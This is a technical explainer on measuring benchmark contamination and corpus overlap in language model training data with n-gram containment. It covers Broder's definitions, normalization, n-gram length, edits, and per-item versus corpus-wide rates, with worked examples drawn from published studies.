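# Measuring benchmark contamination and corpus overlap with n-gram containment

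## What contamination is and how containment measures it

N-gram containment measures how much of one text also occurs in another. It is the fraction of the first text's distinct n-grams (overlapping runs of n consecutive words or characters) that also appear in the second. It ranges from 0, when the texts share no n-grams, to 1, when the second text contains every n-gram in the first. Language model developers use it mostly to check whether questions from a published test appear in a model's training text. It can also show how much of one training corpus another already contains. The measure comes from work in the 1990s on near-identical web pages.

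### How test questions get into training text

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it practises predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over a very large collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, including web pages, program code, mathematics and scientific literature. About 10 trillion of those tokens are synthetic, meaning language models wrote them.

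Developers test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks. Two of the best known, MMLU and HumanEval, appear in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). MMLU has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval has short programming problems with the tests that a correct program must pass. An item is a single question with its answer, plus the reading passage if there is one.

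Most benchmarks and most of the text in a corpus are public, so the two can overlap in several ways. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for exact strings in web-scale text and used it to trace where copies of benchmark items came from. Some benchmarks had taken their items from the web, as with the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Other quizzes had copied items from a benchmark, as happened with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Blogs and research papers had quoted items as examples. Some items happened to match a page already online. One MMLU question asks what follows if a firm extends its credit period from 30 to 60 days because its competitors have done so. A web page in a crawl from January 2025 has the same question, with the same four options in the same order and the correct letter underneath.

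*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that new benchmarks quickly reappear in code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. *K2-Horizon* adds that contamination can also occur without a crawler, through synthetic data generated from benchmark problems or public datasets that include the evaluation split. A developer can also cheat by deliberately adding benchmark items to the training data to climb a leaderboard.

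It is hard to say how much synthetic text adds to contamination. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a check on web text that language models had rephrased into new formats. The check flagged any document that shared a run of ten tokens with a benchmark item. In the worst configuration, it flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents (0.057%), which the paper calls negligible. But rephrasing can easily break up a run of ten tokens, so the count leaves out benchmark items that appear only in new wording.

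Measured contamination also varies greatly depending on what one counts. Xu and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks, cut each item into 50-character strings starting at successive words, and called it dirty if at least 80% of its strings occurred somewhere in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered 17-terabyte selection from a decade of web crawls, 27.7% of the MMLU items were dirty. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the figure was 40.1%, but that check covered the passages and not the questions. Newer benchmarks start clean and become contaminated over time. None of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 appeared in the older corpora, but three appeared in the January 2025 crawl.

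*K2-Horizon* reports rates that seem tiny by comparison, with at most 0.026% of the documents in any of its datasets matching a benchmark item. The two results come from different corpora and matching rules, but they would be compatible even if those were the same, because one counts benchmark items and the other counts documents. A benchmark has a few thousand items and a corpus has hundreds of millions of documents or more, so a tiny fraction of the documents can contain a quarter of the benchmark.

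### Why it matters if a model has seen the question

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam. One reasoned through every question and the other had the answer key beforehand, but their scores don't show which is which. A language model trained on a benchmark may be like the second student, and its score may then reflect recall of the benchmark's items rather than the general knowledge or reasoning it was supposed to measure.

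Contamination can inflate benchmark scores by a large amount, but the effect varies. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately planted benchmark data in a pretraining corpus and then tested the resulting models. One experiment separated memorization, where the model stores an example, from exploitation, where it uses the stored example to score higher. Larger models exploited more, as did models that had seen the example more often. Another experiment planted translation pairs in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their translation scores came out well above their real ability, especially for the larger model and for languages with little training text. Memorization does not always lead to exploitation, a point that *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language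 Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) draws from the same line of experiments.

Whether the corpus contains the answer as well as the question presumably matters too. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort their dirty items by what the corpus contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% had the question with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% had the question without its answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the proportions were 58% and 30.2%. A model trained on this text could therefore have learned the answers to most of these items.

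Evidence from models in actual use is harder to get, but OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* provides some. It explains why the company stopped using this benchmark of real bug fixes from open-source software. For some tasks, every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original programmer's fix or specific wording from the problem statement. Models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, because the tests required details that the problem statement left out.

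### What counts as contamination, and who can check

The survey by Cheng and colleagues finds no agreed definition of contamination. For this report, it is most useful to define it broadly, as the presence of benchmark items, or text derived from them, in a model's training data. For borderline cases, Angulo and colleagues suggest asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. It would have if the corpus contains a translated or reworded benchmark question, so this counts as direct contamination, even though a search for matching words may miss it. Keeping a medical benchmark private would not prevent exposure if the benchmark draws on published case reports that are also in the corpus. Angulo and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, and an overlap check on the items will usually miss them.

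Decontamination means removing benchmark text from the training data or removing the affected items from the benchmark. It is easy to confuse with deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated text within a training corpus or between two corpora. Both rely on counting shared n-grams, and developers often run them in the same pipeline, but they have different purposes, which affects which formula is appropriate.

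Measuring overlap with the training data requires access to that data, so Cheng and colleagues class n-gram overlap as a white-box method. They distinguish it from gray-box methods, which use partial information such as token probabilities, and black-box methods, which use only the model's outputs. A model's developer can compute containment, but outsiders can do so only if the developer publishes the corpus, as the K2 Team did for much of theirs. Angulo and colleagues argue that the truthful entry under contamination for a closed model is therefore often "unknown", because probing a model from outside cannot establish that overlap is absent.

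Searching public crawls, as Xu and colleagues did, is a partial substitute. It shows which items a developer could have collected, but not whether a particular model trained on them. That depends on filtering that outsiders rarely see.

### Broder's two definitions

The formulas come from Andrei Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997). The web was filling up with copies of the same pages, and Broder wanted to define precisely when two documents are "roughly the same" and when one is "roughly contained" in the other. *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, by Broder, Glassman and colleagues, describes the immediate application, which was to group 30 million pages that the AltaVista search engine had collected in 1996.

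The method first turns each document into a sequence of tokens. A token is whatever unit one chooses to compare, such as a letter, a word, a whole line, or one of the word pieces that a language model reads. This step also removes details that should not count, such as capitalization and punctuation. An n-gram is any run of n consecutive tokens. Broder called such a run a shingle because neighboring runs overlap like the shingles on a roof, and the word is still common where a text is treated as the set of its n-grams. A text of L tokens has L − n + 1 positions where an n-gram can start. A text with fewer than n tokens has no n-grams, so its containment is undefined.

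Write S(A) for the set of distinct n-grams in text A, and put bars around a set to count its members. Then

containment of A in B = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

resemblance of A and B = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

Containment and resemblance both start with the number of n-grams that two texts, A and B, share. The containment of A in B is that number divided by the number of n-grams in A, so it can change if the texts are swapped. Resemblance divides by the number of n-grams that occur in either text, so the order doesn't matter. Most people now call resemblance Jaccard similarity.

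Broder's example uses words as tokens. Let A be "a rose is a rose is a rose" and B be "a rose is a flower which is a rose". The original paper gives the resemblances for n = 1, 2 and 3; the other values in this table follow from the definitions.

| n | Distinct n-grams in A | Distinct n-grams in B | Shared | Containment of A in B | Containment of B in A | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
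| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For n = 3, A has eight words and six positions, but only three distinct runs, "a rose is", "rose is a" and "is a rose". B begins with the first two and ends with the third, so the containment of A in B is 1 even though A does not occur in B. A text that occurs inside another as an unbroken stretch always has a containment of 1, but this example shows that a containment of 1 does not guarantee such an occurrence.

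At n = 4, the runs of A are "a rose is a", "rose is a rose" and "is a rose is". B has only the first, so the containment is 1/3. At n = 5, no runs match. Longer n-grams capture more of the word order, so they are harder to match by accident. Small edits also disrupt more of them, because changing a single token affects n shingles, as Broder notes.

Containment depends on which text comes first, so "50% containment" is ambiguous unless the direction is stated. The two containment columns show that with n = 2, every 2-gram in A is also in B, but only half of the 2-grams in B are in A. For contamination, the benchmark item should come first and the training text second, because the question is whether the item is present, regardless of what else the training text contains. The new corpus goes first when measuring how much of it an existing corpus already covers.

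The table counts each distinct n-gram once, which is one of two options that Broder gives. The other keeps repeats by numbering them, in effect treating the text as a multiset, so the first and second "a rose is" count as different members. A then has six members at n = 3 and B can match only three of them, so the containment of A in B drops from 1 to 1/2. For n = 1, 2 and 4 it is 7/8, 5/7 and 1/5. Broder found the version with repeats more informative and the version without them more efficient. Contamination checks generally use the latter. The choice hardly matters for an ordinary exam question, which seldom repeats a long run of its own words, but the two versions can give different results for program code or tables.

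Counting repeated n-grams does not preserve the order of the text. Broder points out that the sequences (a, c, a, b, a) and (a, b, a, c, a) differ but have exactly the same 2-grams, each occurring once, so containment is 1 in both directions. A high value means that the n-grams are present, but they determine the sequence only if n is large enough.

The choice of B also matters. Xu and colleagues use a form of containment in which B is an entire corpus, so the strings that make up a dirty item could come from different documents. Other checks are stricter because they compare an item with one training document at a time. The difference could be large with short n-grams, because a corpus of trillions of tokens contains nearly every common phrase.

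### Why a duplicate filter misses a question inside a long page

Containment and Jaccard similarity use the same counts, so one can convert between them. Suppose A has a distinct n-grams, B has b, and the containment of A in B is c. The number they share is then ca. To count the n-grams that occur in either text, add a and b and subtract the shared ones, which the sum has counted twice. This gives

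J = ca / (a + b − ca)

and the lengths of both texts now affect the answer. If A lies wholly inside B, then c = 1 and the formula shrinks to J = a/b.

If a web page with 4,000 shingles includes a word-for-word copy of a question with 40, the question's containment in the page is 1, but the Jaccard similarity of the two is 40/4,000, or 0.01. A filter that looks for duplicates at a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more will miss the copy. It could find the question only in a text of at most 50 shingles, because 40/50 = 0.8.

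To catch the page above, the cut-off on Jaccard similarity would have to be lowered to 0.01. Two unrelated pages of 4,000 shingles each reach that level if they share about 80, which could come from a common footer or cookie notice. The low score comes from the difference in length, so no single cut-off will pick out short texts inside long ones without also picking out many false matches.

Database researchers ran into the same difficulty when looking for tables to join. *LSH Ensemble* (Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search for the set {Ontario, Toronto}. One candidate is a list of three Canadian provinces, including Ontario, and the other is a list of twelve places that includes both Ontario and Toronto. The first list has the higher Jaccard similarity, at 1/4 against 2/12. (The paper prints 0.083 for the second value, which looks like a slip, but the ranking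 is the same.) The second list has the higher containment, at 1 against 1/2, and is the better match for someone who wants a table covering both entries. The paper's search method uses the conversion formula with the numerator and denominator divided by a.

Jaccard similarity is still well suited to deduplication, which aims to find pairs of documents that are nearly interchangeable. A deduplication tool that treated a page quoting an exam question as a duplicate of the question might throw away the page's other 3,960 shingles. Broder shows that 1 − J behaves as a distance, in that going from one document to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. This helps when sorting documents into clusters. Containment cannot be a distance, because the containment of A in B can differ from the containment of B in A.

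Jaccard similarity can work for measuring contamination if the two texts are about the same length. *CHIMERA* (2026), which describes a set of synthetic reasoning problems, compares each training question with the questions in two benchmarks, takes the highest Jaccard similarity, and averages these values over the training set. With 8-grams, the average was zero for one benchmark and 0.00000789 for the other. A single verbatim copy would add 1 to the sum being averaged, so the second average rules out even one copy unless the training set has more than about 126,000 questions. This result depends on comparing questions with questions, because long worked solutions in the training text would have lowered the similarity score of a copied question, and the copy could have been missed.

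The Reflection Team used both measures for Beam, a recent model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team screened samples for a later stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. The team represented each sample as a set of character 7-grams and compared it with samples already on file, including those from evaluations. A hashing method retrieved likely matches, and the team then computed the exact Jaccard similarity for each. The cut-off was 0.95 between two training samples, but the team lowered it to 0.80 for comparisons involving an evaluation sample to catch more matches.

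The lower cut-off of 0.80 can miss a sample that contains an entire evaluation question. A question of 200 characters has 194 character 7-grams, if none repeats. A sample that contains the whole question can have at most 242 distinct 7-grams before the similarity falls below 0.80, which leaves room for 48 more characters. A sentence of instructions in front of the question would often exceed that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists paraphrases, translations and "short questions embedded in much longer documents" among the cases that can have low Jaccard similarity, and calls the procedure a practical but imperfect control. The weakness probably does less harm at this stage than it would in pretraining, since many of the samples are themselves single tasks of roughly the same form as the evaluation items.

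For the pretraining corpus, the same team chose containment because a question may sit in the middle of a long web page, and unrelated text around it should not dilute the match. The team computed the fraction of an evaluation sample's distinct 13-grams, measured in tokens, that appear in a training document, and removed the document if the fraction reached 30% for any sample. A question of 60 tokens has 48 distinct 13-grams, assuming no repeats. Fifteen of them are enough to reach the threshold, and an unbroken copy of 27 tokens contains that many, however long the page is.

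## Choosing what to compare: text fields, n-gram length and unit of measurement

The formula for containment does not specify which differences in spelling and layout to ignore, whether a token is a word or something smaller, which parts of a benchmark item to look for, or how long the n-grams should be. The Beam team used runs of 13 model tokens, while other developers have chosen differently. A lightly edited copy of a question can score 0.92 under one reasonable set of choices and 0 under another.

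### Which differences to ignore

Copies of a question on different web pages usually differ in small ways, such as spacing, line breaks or capitalization. Many checks therefore normalize the text first, rewriting it in a standard form so that these differences don't hide a match. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open pretraining dataset, uses a typical procedure. It converts variant characters to standard ones (the single character "ﬁ" becomes the letters f and i), puts everything in lower case, splits the text into words, and removes very common English words such as "the". It then forms 13-grams from the remaining words.

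The benchmark and the corpus have to be normalized in the same way, since a lower-case question will not match a page that keeps its capitals. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) did this in *MultiSynt/MT* when they checked 155 million English web documents before translating them. Xu and colleagues did not normalize at all. Their search engine finds exact strings, capitals included, and they warn that it may miss copies with small differences. One differing capital letter prevents a match for every 50-character string that includes it, so the lack of normalization is more likely to make their contamination rates too low than too high.

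Dropping common words makes each n-gram span more of the original text. If such words make up a third to a half of a text, as they often do in English, 13 remaining words span about 20 to 26 words of the original. A match that long is unlikely to be an accident, and replacing "a" with "the" no longer prevents a match. But a question of 20 words may keep only 10 to 13 of them, so it has one 13-gram or none.

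Normalization can also remove differences that matter. If a check deletes all punctuation and symbols, "x + 3" and "x − 3" both become "x 3", and a benchmark problem can match a different problem on a school worksheet. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared four overlap measures, two of which kept capitals and punctuation, on 13 benchmarks. For one family of models on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, those two better identified the questions on which the models had an advantage. Singh and colleagues suspect that normalization did some harm there, though they didn't see this pattern on any other benchmark.

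Matching mathematical notation takes more than converting text to lower case. A web page may write one half as 1/2 where the benchmark has the LaTeX `\frac{1}{2}`. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes the same kind of mismatch in page transcriptions collected to train a document-reading model. Stray LaTeX, HTML and Markdown rarely bothered human readers but interfered with the search for duplicates, so the pipeline converts everything to one format before comparing. A contamination check on a mathematics benchmark probably needs a similar step, because otherwise it will find only copies that use the benchmark's own notation.

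For program code, one must also decide which parts to treat as interchangeable. *STRIDE* (2024), a method for inferring variable types in decompiled programs, matches n-grams of code tokens. Two of its datasets replace all text strings with one placeholder and all numbers with another, so n-grams that differ only in those values still match. A contamination check that did the same would catch a copied solution with altered constants, but it would also match many unrelated programs, because short loops and function headers look much alike without their values. It could still miss a copy if the variables had been renamed.

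### Words, model tokens or characters

An n of 13 means little without a unit. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses runs of 13 words, following the check that OpenAI ran for GPT-3. Singh and colleagues get their best results with 8 model tokens, and Xu and colleagues use 50 characters. Eight model tokens are about six English words, and 50 characters are eight or nine, since words average about five letters plus a space. The 13-word run is therefore about twice as long as the 8-token run.

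The number of tokens per word is very different in other languages. In *Latxa*, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) built a corpus for training models in Basque, which uses word endings for much of what English expresses in separate words. The corpus has 1.22 billion words, which become 4.17 billion tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 2, the model they started from. At that ratio of 3.4 tokens per word, an 8-token run of Basque is little more than two words long, and a corpus would contain most such runs by chance. A developer who applies one token-based setting to many languages is in effect using a much shorter n in some of them.

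Model tokens are convenient because developers have to split the corpus into them for training anyway. But many vocabularies encode a word differently at the start of a line than after a space, so two visibly identical sentences may not match at the edges. Contamination figures for the same corpus can also change when a new model uses a new vocabulary. Words avoid both problems but, unlike characters, require a rule for splitting text, which is hard to devise for languages written without spaces, such as Chinese or Thai.

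### Question, answer or passage

A benchmark item usually has several parts, and you can check for any of them. Xu and colleagues searched for the question alone, because it is usually long enough to identify the item, while the answer may be a single letter or number. For benchmarks that ask about a reading passage, they searched for the passage. Singh and colleagues attached the correct option to each multiple-choice question. *K2-Horizon* splits each item into question, answer and passage, so that a document with only the question scores lower than one with the whole item.

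The MMLU question about extending a firm's credit period shows how much this can matter. In the version Xu and colleagues print, the four options are numbered 0 to 3, while the web page with the copy labels them A to D. The question alone has 25 words, which give 13 13-grams. All of them are on the page, so containment is 1. With the options and their labels, the item has 48 words and 36 13-grams. Every 13-gram that reaches into the options includes at least one label, so none of these match. Containment drops to 13/36, or 0.36, although the page copies everything except the labels. Removing the labels from both texts would bring it back to 1.

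Idahl and colleagues format each item the way a widely used testing program presents it to a model. This is a sensible default, but it can easily add labels and other words that no web page has. Matching the letter of the correct answer does not help, since every corpus is full of single letters. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, got fewer false matches on multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the full text of the answers instead of the letters.

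The Olmo team also had trouble with passages. The first version of its matching tool, Decon, mishandled the benchmark DROP because DROP asks short questions about a passage, and joining the parts into one text gives the passage nearly all the weight. For example, with n = 8, a 200-word passage joined to a 12-word question has 205 n-grams, of which 193 lie within the passage, 5 lie within the question and 7 straddle the two. A page with only the passage scores 0.94, while a page with only the question scores 0.02. The team changed Decon to compare the parts separately. It now relies mainly on the question and uses answer and passage matches as supporting evidence when the question is short or edited.

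A match on the passage alone often doesn't indicate contamination. Etxaniz and colleagues found heavy overlap between their corpus and the Basque version of QNLI, which asks whether a given text answers a question. Those texts come from Wikipedia, as does part of the corpus. The researchers did not count the items as contaminated, because the questions and answers did not appear alongside the texts in the corpus.

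Some experimental evidence supports checking for the answer separately. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on three corpora: a clean one, the same corpus plus the texts of the test items, and the same corpus plus those texts with the test prompts and correct answers. On SQuAD, scored by word overlap with the right answer, the clean model got 9.07, the model trained with the texts got 9.78, and the model trained with the answers as well got 11.45. Scores on summarising news rose in the same order. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, however, the text alone helped more, with 54.9% correct against 51.0% with the answers and 48.3% for the clean model. Models this small are weak evidence for the size of the effect today, but the results are a reason to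 report matches on the question and matches on the answer as separate figures.

One can also trim the training text. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reduces each training sample to its problem statement before comparing it with benchmark questions, since that is where a question could leak. Trimming makes little difference to containment but would help Jaccard similarity considerably.

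### How closely to space the n-grams

The definition of containment uses every n-gram, each starting one token after the last. The distance between starting points is the stride, and a larger stride means fewer n-grams to look up. Decon looks up non-overlapping n-grams at regular intervals in a training document. When one matches a benchmark item, Decon checks the text on both sides to see how far the match extends.

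It is easy to work out what a larger stride can miss. A copied run of r tokens contains r − n + 1 n-grams in a row. If the lookups are s tokens apart, one of them is certain to land on a copied n-gram provided that r − n + 1 is at least s, or in other words

r ≥ n + s − 1

When the n-grams sit end to end, s equals n, and the tool always detects a copied run of at least 2n − 1 tokens. That is 9 tokens for Decon's default of n = 5, and 15 tokens for n = 8, the length that *K2-Horizon* uses for questions. The tool can miss shorter runs, and if exactly n tokens match, it has only a 1 in n chance of detecting them. This limitation seems minor, since a copied exam question is usually longer than 15 tokens.

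Sampling strings from each item is riskier, because chance partly determines which lightly overlapping items get flagged. Singh and colleagues report that, for GPT-4, OpenAI checked only three random 50-character strings from each example. Suppose one match is enough to flag an item. If half of the item's strings occur in the corpus, three draws will flag it with probability 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. If only a tenth of them occur, the probability is still about 0.27.

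### What one changed word costs

A longer n makes containment more sensitive to edits. A 50-word item has 50 − 13 + 1 = 38 n-grams at n = 13. If a web page copies the item but replaces one word near the middle, it lacks the 13 n-grams that contain the original word. Containment is then 25/38, or 0.66, although 98% of the words are unchanged.

Token coverage is the fraction of an item's tokens that lie inside at least one n-gram found in the corpus. It drops less when a word is replaced. In the example, every word except the replaced one lies inside a matching 13-gram, so coverage is 49/50, or 0.98.

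The position and kind of edit also affect the scores. Replacing the first word breaks only one n-gram and leaves containment at 0.97. Inserting a word in the middle breaks 12 n-grams, so containment falls to 0.68, but coverage stays at 1 because every original word still lies inside a match.

Several edits together can reduce the score to zero. The table compares changing one word in the middle of the item with changing words 10, 20, 30 and 40.

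| n | n-grams in the item | Containment, one change | Coverage, one change | Containment, four changes | Coverage, four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 43 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 41 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 38 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

With four changes, the unbroken stretches are nine words long, except for the last, which is ten. At n = 8, each stretch still holds two or three n-grams, for a total of 11 out of 43. At n = 13, no n-gram fits into any stretch, so both measures are 0. Coverage falls only slightly as long as n-grams fit between the edits, then drops to 0 when none fit.

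Evenly spaced edits are the worst case. If the same four changes fall on neighboring words in the middle, containment at n = 13 is 22/38, or 0.58. For edits at random places there is a simple average. Let e be the probability that any given token differs from the original, independently of the others. An n-gram survives only if all n of its tokens do, so the expected containment is

(1 − e)ⁿ

if one ignores chance matches and repeated n-grams. Expected coverage follows from the same idea. A token well inside a long text belongs to n different n-grams, and coverage counts it if at least one of them survives. The chance that the earliest of these n-grams survives is (1 − e)ⁿ. Each of the other n − 1 is the first survivor only if it is intact and the token just before it is not, which has probability e(1 − e)ⁿ. Adding these up gives an expected coverage of (1 − e)ⁿ × (1 + (n − 1)e).

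| Share of tokens changed | Containment, n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 13 | Coverage, n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

If one word in ten of a text is changed at random, a reader would still recognize it at once, but its containment at n = 13 is only about a quarter. Real edits tend to cluster, so actual copies probably have somewhat higher containment.

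Experiments show that the choice of n matters a great deal. Singh and colleagues tried n = 8, 10, 13 and 20, counted in model tokens. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, 67.9% of the items shared at least one 8-gram with the training corpus of the first Llama models, but only 33.8% shared a 10-gram. On nearly all the benchmarks, lengths above 8 missed items on which the models seemed to benefit from the overlap. This is good evidence against using 13-token n-grams to find every affected item. It does not show that 8 is the best length, because they tried nothing shorter and because shorter n-grams produce more accidental matches.

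Another way to handle edits is to keep n the same and let a match continue across a few differing tokens. The developers of Llama 2 allowed up to four mismatches. Singh and colleagues found that allowing mismatches raised the scores but hardly changed how items ranked by contamination. On every benchmark, the rank correlation between scores with no mismatches allowed and scores with five allowed was at least 0.978. They attribute the stable ranking to the allowance covering only replaced tokens, so that an inserted or deleted token still ends the match.

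### Items shorter than n

An item shorter than n has no n-grams, so it gets no score. A program may well record the missing score as 0, which makes an unchecked item look clean. Many quiz questions are shorter than 13 words, so a fixed n of 13 leaves much of a quiz benchmark unchecked.

Etxaniz and colleagues dealt with this by varying n. They evaluated their Basque models on a dozen benchmarks whose items ranged from one word to several hundred. For each benchmark, they set n in turn to the minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum item length. At each n, they reported the percentage of items at least n words long that had a matching run of n words. They lowercased the text and removed common words. Some of their results follow, with n in brackets.

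| Benchmark | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Longest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusProficiency (language exams) | 34.1% (3) | 6.4% (4) | 0.6% (6) | 0% (21) |
| EusTrivia (quiz questions) | 7.1% (4) | 1.3% (5) | 0% (7) | 0% (21) |
| EusExams (public service exams) | 13.6% (6) | 7.1% (9) | 0.1% (15) | 0% (105) |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 97.1% (3) | 71.0% (5) | 16.4% (10) | 0% (84) |
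| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 0% (40) | 0% (51) | 0% (64) | 0% (138) |

At least three quarters of the EusProficiency questions have six words or fewer, so a 13-gram check would have skipped them. The method gives each benchmark a set of figures suited to its items. It also shows how quickly the number of matches falls as n grows, which a single percentage can't show. Etxaniz and colleagues attribute the remaining EusExams matches to the names of laws, plans and public offices, which are on the web anyway. They inspected the matches by hand and saw no sign that the corpus contained the questions together with their answers.

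The figures are harder to compare across benchmarks, though, because 6.4% refers to runs of four words and 7.1% to runs of nine. The same n is also a stricter test for short items than for long ones. At n = 4, a four-word question has to occur in full, while a 20-word question counts as matched if the corpus contains any four consecutive words of it. The percentages further to the right are also based on fewer items. Only about a quarter of the 16,774 EusExams questions have 15 words or more, so 0.1% at that length means roughly four questions.

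A less radical solution is to vary n within a narrow range. OpenAI used lengths from 8 to 13 for GPT-3, depending on the benchmark, and Idahl and colleagues index all n-grams of length 8 to 13. Neither approach gives a score to a five-word question.

### Counting n-grams or counting tokens

Developers have used both containment and token coverage, and have reported both as the percentage of an item that is contaminated. Jiang and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM team classified items by the share of their 8-grams found in the corpus, while the Llama 2 team used the share of their tokens in a matching run. The same percentage is harder to reach with n-grams than with tokens.

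For a single unbroken match of r tokens in an item of L tokens, coverage is r/L and containment is (r − n + 1)/(L − n + 1). With L = 50, r = 20 and n = 13, coverage is 0.40 and containment is 0.21. If no n-gram repeats, coverage is always at least as high as containment. Subtracting n − 1 from both the numerator and denominator of a fraction below 1 makes it smaller, and splitting the matched tokens into more runs reduces the number of matching n-grams further.

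Coverage and containment differ most when a match consists of separate pieces. If the first half of a 26-word item occurs on one page and the second half on another, two matching 13-grams include every word, so coverage is 1. The item's other 12 13-grams cross the join and don't match, so containment is 2/14, or 0.14. Coverage is better for finding a copy with a few scattered edits, while containment is better for detecting that the matching pieces do not belong together.

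### One document or the whole corpus

Even a containment of 1 does not mean that the pieces belong together if the comparison is with a whole corpus. Suppose an item has 40 shingles, and each of ten web pages contains four of them, all different. The corpus as a whole contains all 40, so corpus-wide containment is 1.0. The best single page contains 4 of 40, so single-document containment is 0.1. In symbols, with D standing for a document in the corpus,

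corpus-wide containment = |S(A) ∩ (union of all S(D))| / |S(A)|

single-document containment = the largest value of |S(A) ∩ S(D)| / |S(A)| over all D

The corpus-wide figure is never the lower of the two. Adding documents can raise it but not lower it, so a larger corpus will tend to look more contaminated even if nothing was copied. Longer strings reduce this problem, because scattered pages would seldom contain most of a question's 50-character strings, the length Xu and colleagues use. A language model reviewed the items they had labeled dirty in the DCLM-baseline corpus and judged only 1% to be superficial matches.

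Singh and colleagues propose a measure that searches the whole corpus but doesn't add up separate matches. They divide the length of the longest single stretch of the item that occurs anywhere in the corpus by the item's length. Say the 40 shingles above are 11-grams from a 50-token item, and each page contains four in a row. The longest stretch is then 14 tokens and the score is 0.28, whereas token coverage would be 1. However, changing one word in the middle of an otherwise perfect copy halves the score. Even so, they detected an effect on test scores in more cases with this measure than with the other three they tried.

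Whether to measure overlap per document or across the whole corpus should probably depend on the purpose. Deleting contaminated documents requires a figure for each document, which *K2-Horizon* computes. A corpus-wide figure can reflect overlap that a document-level check underestimates, such as a quiz with questions on one page and answers on another.

### From items to a rate for the benchmark

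To summarize a whole benchmark in a single number, one can either pool the items, dividing the total number of shared n-grams by the total number of n-grams in the benchmark, or count the items whose containment is above some threshold. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items of equal length. Pooled containment is 0.10 if the corpus has complete copies of ten items and nothing of the rest, and also if it has a tenth of the n-grams in every item. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of contaminated items is 10% in the first case and 0% in the second.

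The two situations call for different responses, so the share of items is the more useful figure for a benchmark. Pooling also gives long items more influence. If the ten copied items have 400 n-grams each and the other 90 have 40 each, the pooled figure rises to 4,000/7,600, or 0.53, while the share of items is still 10%. This weighting is an advantage when measuring how much of a new training corpus an old one already contains, because a long document contributes more training text than a short one.

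Some published rates measure the share of training documents that match a benchmark, rather than the share of benchmark items found in the training data. Idahl and colleagues flagged 34,969 of about 155 million documents, or 0.023%. The paper prints 0.0002%, apparently the plain fraction with a percent sign added. Two thirds of the flagged documents (23,275) matched BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with passages. We cannot tell from this count whether the documents contain most of the benchmark's 3,270 items or many copies of a few.

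*K2-Horizon* reports both documents and matches, where a match pairs one document with one benchmark item. The K2 Team removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches. For Codeforces programming contest problems, 3,826 matches came from 3,730 documents, about one each. For GSM8K, 5,218 matches came from only 966 documents, more than five each, which suggests that some of those documents are collections of benchmark problems. A rate per document or per item would not have shown this difference.

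Some checks test only whether a text shares at least one n-gram with the benchmark. *MeditronFO* (2026), on language models for clinical use, does this with 8-grams, but only to select training samples for a closer comparison. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* uses 13-grams of words, and removed about 820,000 of 630 million documents (0.13%). It also rescanned the benchmark items using several other developers' definitions. For nine of its twelve tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any of the training samples it examined.

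## Computing containment over a very large corpus

Containment is easy to compute for one benchmark item and one document, but a full check involves thousands of items and a billion or more documents. Comparing every pair would take trillions of comparisons, nearly all between texts that share no n-grams. Practical methods avoid this by storing n-grams in a data structure that allows fast lookups. The main choice is whether to store the n-grams of the benchmark or of the corpus.

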